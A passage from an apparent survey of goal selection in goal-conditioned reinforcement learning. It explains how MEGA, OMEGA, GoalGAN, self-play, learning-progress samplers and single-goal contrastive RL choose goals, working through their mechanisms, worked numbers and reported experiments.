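KL(q ‖ p_ag) + H[q].

The first term favours outcomes unlike those in the history, and the second favours varied outcomes. Their sum is the expected surprise of the attempt's outcome.

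The agent doesn't know q, and by the time it has attempted a goal often enough to estimate q well, the goal is no longer rare. Pitis and colleagues therefore assume that the agent always achieves the goal it pursues. The second term is then zero and the first is −log p_ag(ĝ), so the best goal to command is the one with the lowest density in the history.

The assumption matters most for hard goals. Suppose the arm always pushes the puck left when told to, but often leaves it at the start when told to push it right. Pushing right has the higher expected score only if the arm succeeds at least 65 per cent of the time, but the minimum-density rule chooses it regardless of the success rate.

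On a line of 101 positions, Pitis and colleagues compared the rule with an oracle that knows q. Attempts reached the goal 40 per cent of the time and otherwise missed by one or two positions. The rule raised the entropy almost as fast as the oracle, and much faster than copying past frequencies or sampling evenly from the visited positions. But the misses were small and symmetrical, so they seldom sent the agent back to familiar places. In a maze, an agent that learned an estimate of q needed slightly fewer steps than one using the rule, but took three times as long to run.

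### The working algorithm

At the start of each episode, MEGA draws 100 previously achieved goals at random from the buffer, removes those that seem out of reach, and gives the agent the remaining goal with the lowest estimated density. It estimates density by placing a small Gaussian bump on each of 10,000 stored goals and adding the bumps together.

MEGA draws its candidate goals from the buffer, so places the agent has visited often appear more often among them. A region that makes up 1 per cent of the history appears among 100 candidates about 63 per cent of the time, while a region that makes up 0.01 per cent appears about 1 per cent of the time. MEGA therefore usually chooses a goal from about the rarest hundredth of its history, which gives it limited protection against choosing freak outcomes.

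MEGA evens out the history faster than uniform sampling. After another 100 episodes, uniform sampling would still leave the start with more than half of the total. If the policy reaches every goal, MEGA would leave the start at 70 and raise the left from 20 and the right from 10 to about 65 each.

MEGA tests whether a goal is achievable by estimating its value with the goal-conditioned value function, and discards any candidate whose value is below a cutoff. The cutoff starts at −3, or roughly three steps away. If the agent reaches its goal in more than 70 per cent of the last ten training episodes, the cutoff falls by 1, which allows more distant goals. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 per cent, the cutoff rises by 1. Pitis and colleagues found that this usually made little difference, but it sometimes prevented training from breaking down on a block-stacking task.

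Returning to a rarely visited place doesn't by itself take the agent anywhere new, so MEGA makes the agent act more randomly once it reaches its goal. The agent normally takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, and this rate rises by 10 percentage points each time it achieves its goal during an episode. If it stays at the goal, it soon acts entirely at random. A simulated ant trained this way walked fairly directly to its goal and then wandered around it, which filled in the sparsely visited region. Without the added randomness, results in the point maze were substantially worse. Like Skew-Fit, MEGA relies on chance to discover new states, but it concentrates the random actions at the frontier.

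### How OMEGA returns to the desired goals

MEGA has no preference among equally rare places, so it would keep exploring the whole table even if its users cared about only one corner. OMEGA commands a desired goal with probability α and otherwise uses MEGA's choice, where

α = 1 / max(b + KL(p_dg ‖ p_ag), 1), with b = −3.

In the corner example, α is zero while the history contains no visits to the corner. It rises to about 0.26 when the corner makes up 0.1 per cent of the history, 0.62 at 1 per cent, and 1 from about 1.8 per cent onwards. The offset b matters because the buffer keeps the early episodes spent near the start, which holds down the corner's share. Even a history spread evenly over the 24 squares would give the corner only 4.2 per cent. With b = 1, α would then be 0.24, and OMEGA would still mostly explore.

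This directs exploration toward the desired goals, but only once exploration has come close to them. *DISCOVER* also considers a candidate goal's relevance to the target goal, as well as its novelty and achievability. The value network then has to evaluate goals that the agent may never have reached, and the paper lists this reliance on generalization as a limitation.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* offers some evidence for changing goals during training, although it didn't test OMEGA's schedule. Its agents pursued either the requested goal throughout or intermediate goals drawn from visited states. The results suggest that intermediate goals help while the requested goal is out of reach, but can waste practice once the agent can reach it. On an easy pushing task, agents that pursued the requested goal throughout had a final success rate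 of 74 per cent, against 55 per cent for those with intermediate goals. On a task where an ant had to push a block out of its way, the rates were 20 and 43 per cent. Across nine tasks, all 45 agents with intermediate goals learned to reach the requested goal at least some of the time, compared with 38 of the 45 that pursued it throughout.

### Why the agent need not practise the distribution it is learning

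Skew-Fit seeks high mutual information between the goals it samples and the outcomes. Pitis and colleagues argue that an off-policy agent can pursue one set of goals while learning to reach another. Suppose the arm has mastered the middle of the table. Setting more goals there produces little new data, but episodes aimed at the edge still pass through the middle, and relabeling can use those transitions to keep training the policy on central goals.

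In their account, the pursued goals should raise the entropy of the achieved history, while relabeled updates make the outcome more predictable for any given goal. Together, the two processes push up

H[p_ag] − H(S | G),

which resembles the mutual information that empowerment maximises. Pitis and colleagues describe the match as approximate, partly because the first term covers the whole history while the second depends on the current policy.

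The difference can be large. Suppose random pushes early in training spread the puck evenly over all 24 squares, but the current policy never touches it. The first term is then 4.6 bits and the second is zero, but the mutual information under the current policy is zero. MEGA's objective therefore measures where the puck has been, and whether the agent learns to control it depends on the learning algorithm.

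### Seven samplers on the same base

Pitis and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing goals, all with the same off-policy algorithm (DDPG), relabeling and extra exploration after the agent reaches its goal. These methods choose from goals the agent has already achieved, except when they use the desired goals.

| Sampler | Goal commanded | Pattern in the point maze |
|---|---|---|
| HER | A desired goal | Doesn't reach the target corner |
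| Achieved | A random past goal, much as in RIG | Too many goals near the start |
| Diverse | A past goal with extra weight on rarity, much as in Skew-Fit | Even spread, but slow expansion |
| GoalDisc | The goal with predicted success closest to one half, adapted from GoalGAN | Goes far in some directions and misses nearer openings |
| MinQ | The goal with the lowest estimated value | Similar to GoalDisc |
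| MEGA | The least dense past goal | Expands outwards on all sides |
| OMEGA | MEGA's choice, then increasingly a desired goal | As MEGA, then turns to the target corner |

The four tasks were the point maze, a U-shaped ant maze, pick-and-place with every goal in the air, and stacking two blocks. Only MEGA and OMEGA solved the point maze within a million steps. In the ant maze, GoalDisc succeeded about as quickly as they did. That maze is a single corridor with two turns and no dead ends, so exploring deeply in one direction does little harm. MEGA and OMEGA also learned to stack the blocks without demonstrations.

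Zhao, Sun and Tresp's method replays rare outcomes more often. With it, HER had some success at pick-and-place but none in the point maze, where the gap between the start and the desired goals is wider.

The caption to the main results gives three random seeds per method, while the appendix says five, and both numbers are small. The researchers also tuned the shared settings for a MEGA agent in the point maze and used them for every sampler, which may have favoured MEGA there. Still, the failures fit the mechanism. When stacking blocks, the Achieved agent reached nearly 100 per cent of the goals it set itself, because it set goals it had already mastered.

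The larger speed-ups in the paper come from comparisons between agents with different base algorithms. MEGA and OMEGA were nearly 100 times faster in the point maze, and about 10 times faster in the ant maze, than agents built on PPO, an on-policy algorithm. In a smaller ant maze, MEGA was more than 1,000 times faster than the published GoalGAN, which used another on-policy algorithm. But plain HER also solved the smaller maze much faster than GoalGAN, and Pitis and colleagues attribute most of that gain to off-policy learning and relabeling.

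### Goals off the table

MEGA's success at stacking began to decline after about 5 million steps. The table had no walls, and the arm often knocked a block onto the floor. These floor positions were in the buffer but rare, so MEGA began to set them as goals, although the arm could seldom get a block to them again. OMEGA remained stable because by then it mostly set the desired stacking goals.

Pitis and colleagues present this as a failure to judge which goals are achievable. Better judgement might not be enough, because the objective rewards new outcomes whether or not the agent can repeat them. A block knocked off the table ends up in an unusual place that varies from one attempt to the next. Both properties raise the expected entropy gain, so even an oracle that knew q might choose a command that led the agent to knock the block off.

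The researchers warn that an agent that sets its own goals without constraints may start to set unsafe ones. A designer could remove positions off the table from the candidate goals, but the arm could still knock blocks off the table while pursuing a permitted goal near the edge.

### What counts as rare depends on the encoding

Density is probability per unit of goal space, so stretching the space changes which goals look rare. Let x be the puck's position across the table, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and suppose the puck has been everywhere equally often. If the goal is encoded as x² instead of x, positions on the right are spread further apart and their density falls, so the right edge appears ten times rarer than the point at x = 0.1. An agent that maximised the entropy of x² would have the puck in the right half of the table three quarters of the time.

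A learned encoder can have a similar effect to squaring a coordinate, stretching some differences and compressing others without anyone noticing. Pitis and colleagues point out that MEGA is sensitive to such distortions, although this caused no trouble in their tests. They suspect MEGA worked largely because its goals were meaningful positions with two to six coordinates. In such a space, irrelevant changes elsewhere in the scene cannot make a state look new.

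*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates density on a chosen projection of the state, to focus exploration on the relevant parts. It samples behaviours in inverse proportion to their density instead of always taking the rarest. According to *SUN*, visit counts help little with camera images because almost every image is unique.

A more flexible density model can help with complicated distributions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (2025) uses normalizing flows, networks that turn a simple distribution into a complex one whose density can still be calculated. A single network estimates both how likely the agent is to reach a goal and how densely it has covered the space around that goal. When goals were chosen to maximise the entropy of coverage, the agent kept improving after a competing strategy had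 levelled off. Even a perfect density model would still depend on the coordinates it receives.

### Frontier selection since MEGA

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) uses a simplified version of MEGA called GoalKDE. It fits a kernel density estimate to the replay buffer and sets the stored state with the lowest density as the goal. The paper's overview describes this as sampling under-visited states, but the published algorithm chooses the minimum deterministically. It also has no value cutoff and no extra exploration after the agent reaches a goal.

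Their agent practises without rewards, then must infer a goal from one demonstration and reach it. On a simple arm-reaching task, GoalKDE gave nearly perfect imitation. With an ant and a pushing arm, it did not beat training on the test goals themselves. In three mazes of increasing size, the GoalKDE agent kept its performance with longer training, while the agent trained on test goals failed. The appendix lists only one training seed, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In the ant task, some of the gap remained even when the agent received the true goal. Wantlin and colleagues think this was probably because GoalKDE's goals differed from the test goals. That suggests a limit to the off-policy argument, since a finite network trained mostly on frontier data may be less accurate elsewhere.

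*SUN* scores each goal by multiplying an estimate of how easily the agent can reach it from its current state by the inverse of the goal's visit count. If the agent needs k steps and γ is 0.98, that estimate is 0.98^k. A goal 10 steps away with 10 visits scores 0.08, and a goal 100 steps away with one visit scores 0.13, so the agent heads for the distant one. An unreachable goal should score zero however rare it is.

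In two grid worlds with isolated rooms or a one-way trap, selection by novelty alone chose unreachable goals about eight times as often as SUN did. Novelty alone worked well in a task where every goal was reachable. SUN also drops a goal mid-episode if the goal's estimated value falls below its level when the agent chose it, which helps when the agent has entered a room it cannot leave. The paper used 20 seeds. It didn't run MEGA itself, and its novelty-only agent is closer to MEGA without the cutoff.

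Another way to address the same problem is to exclude the rarest states. The SIERL agent in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) keeps a frontier of state–action pairs, as a search algorithm keeps a list of places still to expand. It removes pairs that it can already reach through well-visited states, and pairs in the lowest tenth by visit count. Among the rest, it favours those with a low estimated cost from the start and onwards to the main goal, and those it has practised more often.

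The difference between SIERL and MEGA had little effect in the one direct test, although the two methods sound like opposites. Sotirchos and colleagues changed SIERL's settings to prefer novelty and ignore path costs, which made it closely imitate MEGA. On a nine-room grid with locked doors, this version performed about as well as the original, though its success on the main goal was slightly noisier. Changing the weights on path costs also had little effect on SIERL, while the threshold for excluding familiar pairs mattered more. The agent could count visits exactly on these small grids, so the result may not carry over to continuous control.

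All these selectors take their goals from places the agent has already visited, so drawing more candidates won't help if no stored state lies on a useful route. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* tested an alternative, a generator that proposes intermediate goals between the agent's current position and the requested goal. The generator was trained on the midpoints of past trajectories. In one version, the agent replaced each proposal with the nearest visited state. The table gives the mean success rate over training, with five seeds each.

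| Maze | Visited states | Generated goals | Generated, then moved to the nearest visited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 46% | 61% | 74% |
| Rare gateway | 27% | 52% | 20% |

The generator did better than the pool of visited states in both mazes, although results varied widely between seeds. Replacing each goal it proposed with the nearest visited state improved the average in the first maze but removed the benefit in the second, where that state could be on the wrong side of the gateway. MEGA restricts goals to visited states to guard against impossible ones, but this can also remove the goals that would lead the agent through a narrow passage.

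## Sampling goals by difficulty or learning progress: GoalGAN and its successors

GoalGAN, from Florensa and colleagues, chooses goals by how often the current policy reaches them when given them as targets, whereas RIG, Skew-Fit and MEGA choose goals by how often the agent has visited them. Visit frequency is a poor measure of skill, because an arm can knock a puck into a corner many times without being able to put it there when that is the goal.

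### How GoalGAN finds its goals

In each round of GoalGAN, the agent practises on a batch of goals, and the algorithm calculates its success rate on each one and labels those with a rate between 0.1 and 0.9 "intermediate". A generator network turns random numbers into goals, and a discriminator network learns to output 1 for intermediate goals and −1 for all other goals and anything the generator produces. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator scores near 0. Unlike an ordinary generative adversarial network, which learns only from examples to imitate, GoalGAN also learns from examples to avoid, which helps when a round yields few intermediate goals.

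The next batch takes two thirds of its goals from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, so that the agent keeps practising what it has learned. The algorithm adds random noise to the generated goals, which places some of them slightly beyond the previous batch. A goal enters the store only if its distance from every stored goal exceeds the success tolerance, which prevents the store from filling with near-duplicates.

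An untrained policy would fail at almost every goal in a random batch, leaving none to label as intermediate in difficulty. Florensa and colleagues therefore begin by training the generator on states that the untrained policy visits.

The exact thresholds hardly matter. Most goals get at most four attempts per round, so any lower threshold below 0.25 and any upper threshold above 0.75 give the same labels. In effect, an intermediate goal is one with at least one success and one failure. If the true success rate is p, four attempts give a mixed result with probability

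1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

This is 88 per cent when p is 0.5, 34 per cent when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8 per cent when p is 0.02, so a few goals that the agent almost never reaches still pass the filter.

### Average success and entropy

GoalGAN's objective is the average probability of success over all feasible goals, which the paper calls "coverage". This differs from the entropy of the reached states. A policy that scatters the puck evenly over the 24 squares, whichever square is the goal, has maximum entropy but succeeds only about 4 per cent of the time. A high average success over evenly spread goals requires both high entropy and control over where the puck ends up.

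However, the sampler does not maximise this average directly. Ideally it spreads goals evenly over the intermediate set, but it has no term that rewards a large or varied set.

### Ants, mazes and scarce goals

In the first tests, a simulated four-legged ant had to walk to within half a metre of any point it was given, either in an open square 10 metres wide or in a U-shaped maze. Over ten random seeds, GoalGAN learned faster than all four alternatives. Uniform sampling did badly because the ant wasted most of its attempts on goals that were impossible or still too hard. When the researchers added a penalty for distance from the goal, the ant learned to stand still.

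Only about 20 per cent of the generated goals were of intermediate difficulty, and this share stayed roughly constant as the policy improved. But GoalGAN did nearly as well as an oracle that used far more attempts to test random goals and keep only the intermediate ones. It also did better than a version that trained the generator on every goal in the previous batch. Random noise expanded the range of goals in that version too, so the comparison shows that the difficulty labels helped.

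The researchers next used a maze with several paths, in which a simulated point had to reach any position. Average success rose from 0.014 in the first round to 0.53 in round 10, 0.78 in round 30 and 0.98 in round 100. The generator placed goals along several paths at once without a setting for the number of clusters.

In the last test, a point could move freely along a strip, and the researchers made feasible goals scarcer by adding dimensions in which it could barely move. In two dimensions, 20 per cent of the goal space was feasible. For six, the paper reports 0.023 per cent, although the lengths it states imply about 0.0003 per cent. Uniform sampling got much worse as dimensions were added. GoalGAN declined less because its generator learned to avoid impossible goals, since attempts at them always fail. The test is weak evidence about exploration, though, because the best policy was to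 go straight to the goal, and an agent with a distance reward solved it perfectly.

### The edge of skill

GoalGAN's intermediate set excludes goals the policy has mastered and goals it almost never reaches, so the sampler concentrates on goals the policy can reach only some of the time. These can differ from the goals the agent has rarely visited, which MEGA favours. If the puck has landed in a far corner twice by accident but the arm never gets it there on command, MEGA favours that corner and GoalGAN rejects it. GoalGAN would instead favour a square near the centre that the puck often crosses but where the arm can stop it only half the time, a goal MEGA ignores. GoalGAN would also reject most of the floor positions that disrupted MEGA's block-stacking, because the arm could seldom reproduce them.

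Goals of intermediate difficulty teach the policy most because they produce both successes and failures to compare. *No Regrets* (2024) scores a goal's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that goal. Here p represents the chance of improving and 1 − p the room for improvement. The score peaks at a success rate of one half, which GoalDisc also targets. GoalGAN's labels are a rough version of this score, since two attempts at a goal give one success and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p). *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) still uses the score.

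*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar curve for language models trained with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. The failure rate changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the fraction of answers that are correct, so a model improves about 4.6 times as fast on questions it gets right half the time as on those it gets right one time in ten. If the program that marks the answers accepts wrong ones more often than it rejects right ones, or the reverse, the value of p at which the model improves fastest moves away from one half but stays in the middle range.

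There may also be no goals of intermediate difficulty. In the four-room example, the agent always reaches rooms 1 and 2 and never reaches rooms 3 and 4. Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on some goals will occasionally reach others nearby, which would prevent this. That assumption is more plausible in open terrain, where difficulty increases gradually with distance, than where a locked door blocks the way.

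### Other ways to locate the edge

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, use a second policy to set the goals. This policy, called Alice, acts for a while and then stops. The learner, called Bob, must then either return to Alice's starting state or, after a reset, reach the state where Alice stopped. Bob loses reward for every step it takes. Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's reward is

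max(0, t_B − t_A),

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob took. If Bob fails, t_B is the time that Alice left. With a limit of 80 steps, a 10-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 70 − 10 = 60, while a 35-step task that Bob fails earns only 45 − 35 = 10. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot complete. Visit counts play no part, so Alice can keep sending Bob to a familiar state for as long as Bob has trouble reaching it.

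Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if neither policy can improve while the other stays the same, Bob must take the fastest route between any two states. They assume a finite, deterministic world, starting states that cover all of it, and either actions that Bob can undo or an environment that can reset. In a corridor of 25 positions, self-play eventually matched a bonus for visiting new states. On the ant tasks, it learned more slowly than GoalGAN, even though the plots didn't count Alice's attempts, and she made as many as Bob.

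*Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) introduces SVGG, which replaces GoalGAN's generator with 100 movable candidate goals, called particles. One network predicts the policy's success at each goal, and another model uses the states reached so far to estimate which goals are valid. Each update pulls the particles towards valid goals of medium difficulty and pushes them away from one another, so SVGG explicitly favours varied goals, unlike GoalGAN.

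All the agents compared used the same learning algorithm and hindsight relabeling. SVGG achieved higher average success than MEGA and GoalGAN in four mazes and on two robot-arm tasks with obstacles. It did about as well as its competitors on an ant maze and a pick-and-place task. MEGA discovered the valid goals efficiently, but its success levelled off because it favors rarely visited states as goals, even when the policy still reaches frequently visited ones unreliably. The experiments used only four seeds per task, but this pattern is what one would expect if the states an agent has visited differ from those it can reliably reach.

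When Castanet and colleagues added walls partway through training, SVGG returned to its previous best performance, while MEGA and GoalGAN levelled off below their own earlier bests. Once the policy appears to have mastered all the goals, SVGG's particles spread evenly over the valid ones, so some land in places the new walls have made harder to reach. The failures there attract more particles.

Newer methods measure difficulty in other ways. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a density for the goals the agent is likely to reach and picks goals between a lower and an upper quantile. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) tests candidate goals in a learned world model, keeps those the policy narrowly misses on average, and selects a widely spaced subset of them.

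*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) measures a goal's difficulty after the agent has had several episodes to adapt to it. This keeps goals that the agent fails at first but soon learns to reach, which a sampler based on immediate success might reject as too hard. In grid worlds, the method beat DIAYN and other curricula. However, the trained policy does not take a goal as input and must discover the task from its rewards, so a user cannot directly tell it which goal to reach.

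*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cago, which picks goals along an expert's recorded path. Cago finds the furthest point on the path that the agent has visited at least, say, 100 times, and picks a goal near it. The paper treats this point as the limit of the agent's capability, and reports faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods that use demonstrations. But the count includes accidental visits, as well as visits from the later part of each episode, when a separate policy that imitates the expert takes over. The goal-conditioned policy can therefore get credit for places it did not reach itself.

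### Goals that chance decides

Suppose one square of the table lies behind a flap that opens at random in half the episodes, so even a perfect arm succeeds only half the time. Once the arm reaches that limit, practice can no longer improve the policy, but the goal's learnability score stays at its maximum. With four attempts per round, GoalGAN labels the goal intermediate in 88 per cent of rounds. The goal also takes up a growing share of practice as the arm masters others. If the intermediate set starts with ten squares, an ideal sampler picks this one a tenth of the time at first, but once the arm has mastered the other nine, it is the only intermediate goal left. MEGA would eventually switch to other goals, because every success makes this square less rare.

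Florensa and colleagues rule out such goals by assuming that if a goal is reachable, some policy reaches it reliably. They consider this assumption reasonable for any practical robotics problem and call it key to their method, which trains on every goal until the agent reaches it consistently. The assumption is reasonable for an ant on level ground, but less so for a robot that works around people or handles objects that sometimes slip.

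Self-play has the same weakness. Alice can stop just after getting through the flap. Bob then faces a closed flap half the time, so Alice keeps earning reward however skilled Bob becomes. Castanet and colleagues likewise warn that SVGG would need extra uncertainty estimates in stochastic environments to keep the agent from getting stuck on states it cannot control.

A predicted success rate can mislead even when chance plays no part. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which selects reasoning questions for language models, points out that a question's true success rate may be far from one half even when the prediction is close to it. If the model always solves half of a group of similar-looking questions and never solves the rest, a predictor may give 0.5 for all of them and be right on average, although no single question produces a mix of successes and failures. The paper's selector therefore learns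 to predict how much rewards vary between repeated attempts at the same question.

### Learning progress as the reply

A sampler can avoid the flap by choosing goals whose success rate is changing. Learning progress on a goal is its current success rate minus its success rate some time ago. True progress is zero for mastered goals, impossible goals and goals whose success rate stays at 50 per cent because the outcome is random.

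Before GoalGAN, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) built SAGG-RIAC on this idea in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*. They warned that a robot that seeks its largest errors or greatest uncertainty can get trapped in regions where it cannot learn. SAGG-RIAC divides the goal space into regions and scores each attempt by how close the robot came to its goal. A region's interest is the absolute difference between the scores in the older and newer halves of its recent attempts. Because the difference is absolute, a region also becomes interesting when performance falls, for example after a part of the robot breaks.

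When a region has received enough goals, the algorithm tries several random ways to split it and keeps the one that best separates high interest from low. It typically picks 70 per cent of goals from regions in proportion to their interest, 20 per cent from anywhere, and 10 per cent from close to the worst-performing goal in a region chosen by interest. On a jointed arm, a walking robot and an arm with a fishing rod, this method was more efficient than choosing goals at random, and the robots discovered which parts of the goal space they could not reach.

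Measured progress is noisy. Suppose an algorithm compares four recent attempts at the square behind the flap with four earlier ones. Even if the true success rate has not changed, the two estimates will differ by 27 percentage points on average. With 50 attempts in each group, the average difference is still 8 points. Mastered and impossible goals produce no such noise, because their outcomes never vary. With few attempts per goal, absolute learning progress therefore favours goals with success rates near 50%, much as GoalGAN does. Pooling attempts across a region, as SAGG-RIAC does, reduces the noise but hides differences between neighbouring goals.

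Florensa and colleagues compared difficulty and learning progress as criteria on the ant tasks and found very similar learning. Measuring progress took extra attempts because it requires estimates from before and after each update. However, the ant could learn to reach every feasible goal reliably, so the comparison did not test the case in which progress should have an advantage. SAGG-RIAC learned more slowly than GoalGAN because it increasingly chose goals from areas it had already divided into many regions.

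Another approach is to measure how much the agent still has to learn about a goal's value. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) choose goals by how much several value functions disagree about them. VUVC later combined a similar score with a weight for rarity. The estimates for the square behind the flap would differ at first. With enough data, they should all settle on the same average, and the sampler would stop favouring that square even though its success rate was still 50 per cent. This depends on the networks converging, and the experiments covered mazes, ants, and robot arms and hands, but no goals decided by chance.

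On most of 16 tasks, agents learned faster with goals sampled by value disagreement than with goals sampled uniformly or by three methods based on learning progress or related measures. Value disagreement also clearly beat GoalGAN on two ant tasks, but so did plain HER, as in the earlier comparison with MEGA, so the sampler probably accounts for only part of that advantage.

Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, apply learning progress to mutual information. Their agent learns skills, and a classifier predicts from each state which skill the agent is using. The agent more often samples skills whose practice has most improved the classifier's predictions across all skills. An earlier method that favoured the skills with the highest current information score came to practise only a handful, much as the greedy procedure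 in the four rooms would never leave rooms 1 and 2. When skills were sampled by progress, the distribution over 20 skills did not collapse in any of three environments. The skills also became distinguishable sooner than with uniform sampling in the one environment where the researchers compared the skills themselves.

### Language models as goal selectors

Goals described in words can be far too numerous to measure separately. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 25,000 text goals, such as growing a plant or an animal. About 80 per cent were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and only 0.1 per cent involved growing a carnivore. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal.

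Their method uses a copy of the agent's small language model to predict the success rate from the text of the goal. Absolute progress is the size of the difference between the current prediction and an older version's prediction. Because similar descriptions get similar predictions, practice on one plant also updates the estimates for others. Over eight seeds, it was the only method to reach 90 per cent success in every category without expert-made groups of goals. A sampler with expert groups learned faster, because one group contained all the impossible goals and the sampler could easily discard it. The game was deterministic, so the experiments did not test how the predictor handles goals decided by chance, such as a coin flip.

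A language model can also propose goals itself. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it reads the task description and the history of states and goals, then writes the next goal. It is not given measured success rates, so it has to infer from the history what the agent can do.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) combines a language model's judgement with measured progress. It shows that practising the goal with the fastest expected progress is the best choice if all goals matter equally, practice on one goal does not change performance on others, and practice does not affect how fast the agent learns later. These conditions often fail. In a survival game, collecting wood may be worth practising mainly because the agent needs wood to make tools.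 Past progress also cannot rank goals the agent has never reached, because it is zero for all of them, as it would be for rooms 3 and 4.

Before training, a language model estimates how much learning each goal would help the agent learn others. If it rates the link from wood to a workbench at 0.9 and the link from a workbench to a pickaxe at 0.8, wood gets a credit of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 towards the pickaxe, before a discount for the length of the chain. The sampler multiplies the measured progress on each goal by a weight that combines the goal's own importance with these credits. The language model also estimates which skills would show that the agent is ready to attempt a goal it has never reached.

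Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 text goals in Craftax. The gains were largest when the aim was to master a single target, including targets on which sampling by ordinary learning progress achieved little or nothing. When all 256 goals counted, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as subroutines. The method collects the language model's judgements only once, before training, and they cover only how one goal helps another. The sampler stops counting credits towards goals the agent has solved, but does not otherwise correct mistaken links between goals.

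## Exploration when only one goal is commanded

Skew-Fit, MEGA and GoalGAN all vary the goals the agent pursues. Matthews and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that commanding diverse goals can itself encourage exploration. A direct test is to command the same distant goal in every episode. H(G) and the mutual information between goals and outcomes are then both zero, but the history of achieved goals can still spread out because the policy changes during training.

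Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tested training an agent with only one commanded goal. They had expected this to work badly because nothing in the method obviously drives exploration.

### One goal for collecting data, many for learning

Their agent uses contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no reward function. One network turns a state and action into a vector φ(s, a), another turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(s_f), and the inner product of the two vectors is a score. For each stored state and action, the networks learn to give a higher score to a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory than to states from elsewhere in the buffer. With γ at 0.99, each step further ahead is 1 per cent less likely to be chosen as the later state than the step before it.

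After enough training, the score approximates

φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f) = log p(s_f | s, a) − log p(s_f),

where the first probability is the chance of finding the agent in s_f at a later time drawn in this way, and the second is how common s_f is among future states in general. If a certain push leaves the puck in the top left square 20 per cent of the time, and the puck is there 5 per cent of the time overall, the push scores log 4, or about 1.4, for that square. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

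In the SELECT, REWARD and RELABEL template, commanding only one goal means that SELECT always returns that goal. The policy and the value function train with states from later in each trajectory as their goals, as in hindsight relabeling. No training example contains the commanded goal until the agent first reaches it. Before that, the goal's score depends on where the network happens to place ψ(g) and is not an estimate from data.

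### What the original experiments found

Liu and colleagues used four simulated tasks: moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box, inserting a peg into a hole and getting through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 11,724 in the maze and 15,895 with the peg. Before succeeding at the arm tasks, the agent learned to move the hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. The number of distinct object positions grew quickly at first and more slowly once the agent could reach the goal.

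The same algorithm did considerably worse on all four tasks when it drew its commands evenly from a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard goals. When the single goal was close to the start of the maze, the two versions did equally well. Liu and colleagues did not test Skew-Fit, MEGA or GoalGAN, which move their goals outwards as the agent improves. The experiments therefore show that exploration does not require diverse commands, but they do not show that a good sampler would do worse than a single goal.

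Relabeling alone does not produce the effect. An agent that combined hindsight experience replay with a standard off-policy algorithm rarely reached the single goal on any task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the value function's two vectors with one network that takes the state, action and goal together, the single-goal agent did worse than the agent with varied goals. Training the policy only on the commanded goal also lowered the success rate on the block task, so the agent benefits from learning about many goals even though it pursues only one.

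### How visited places stop resembling the goal

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explores. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, propose an account that begins with the policy. Suppose φ(s, a) equals the average of ψ over the states that follow the action. The action's score for goal g is then the average, over those states, of

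ψ(s) · ψ(g).

A policy that maximises the score therefore acts as if this number were its reward at every step. It heads for places whose vectors resemble the goal's vector, whether or not those places are near the goal.

Training then changes which states resemble the goal. An untrained network gives nearly all states similar vectors, so almost every state resembles the goal. If every vector has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part along ψ(g) and an individual part, the shared part adds the same amount to every score. It does not help distinguish true futures from other states, so the training gradient does not change it and lengthens the individual parts. Rescaling each vector to length 1 then shrinks the shared part, which makes the states less similar to the goal.

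For example, suppose a state's shared part is 0.8 and its individual part is 0.6. If an update lengthens the individual part to 0.8, rescaling brings both to 0.71, so the state's resemblance to the goal falls from 0.8 to 0.71. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that repeated updates reduce this resemblance to zero for the states in the data. The proof assumes that the goal is absent from the data, its vector stays fixed, and all the states start out alike in the way described.

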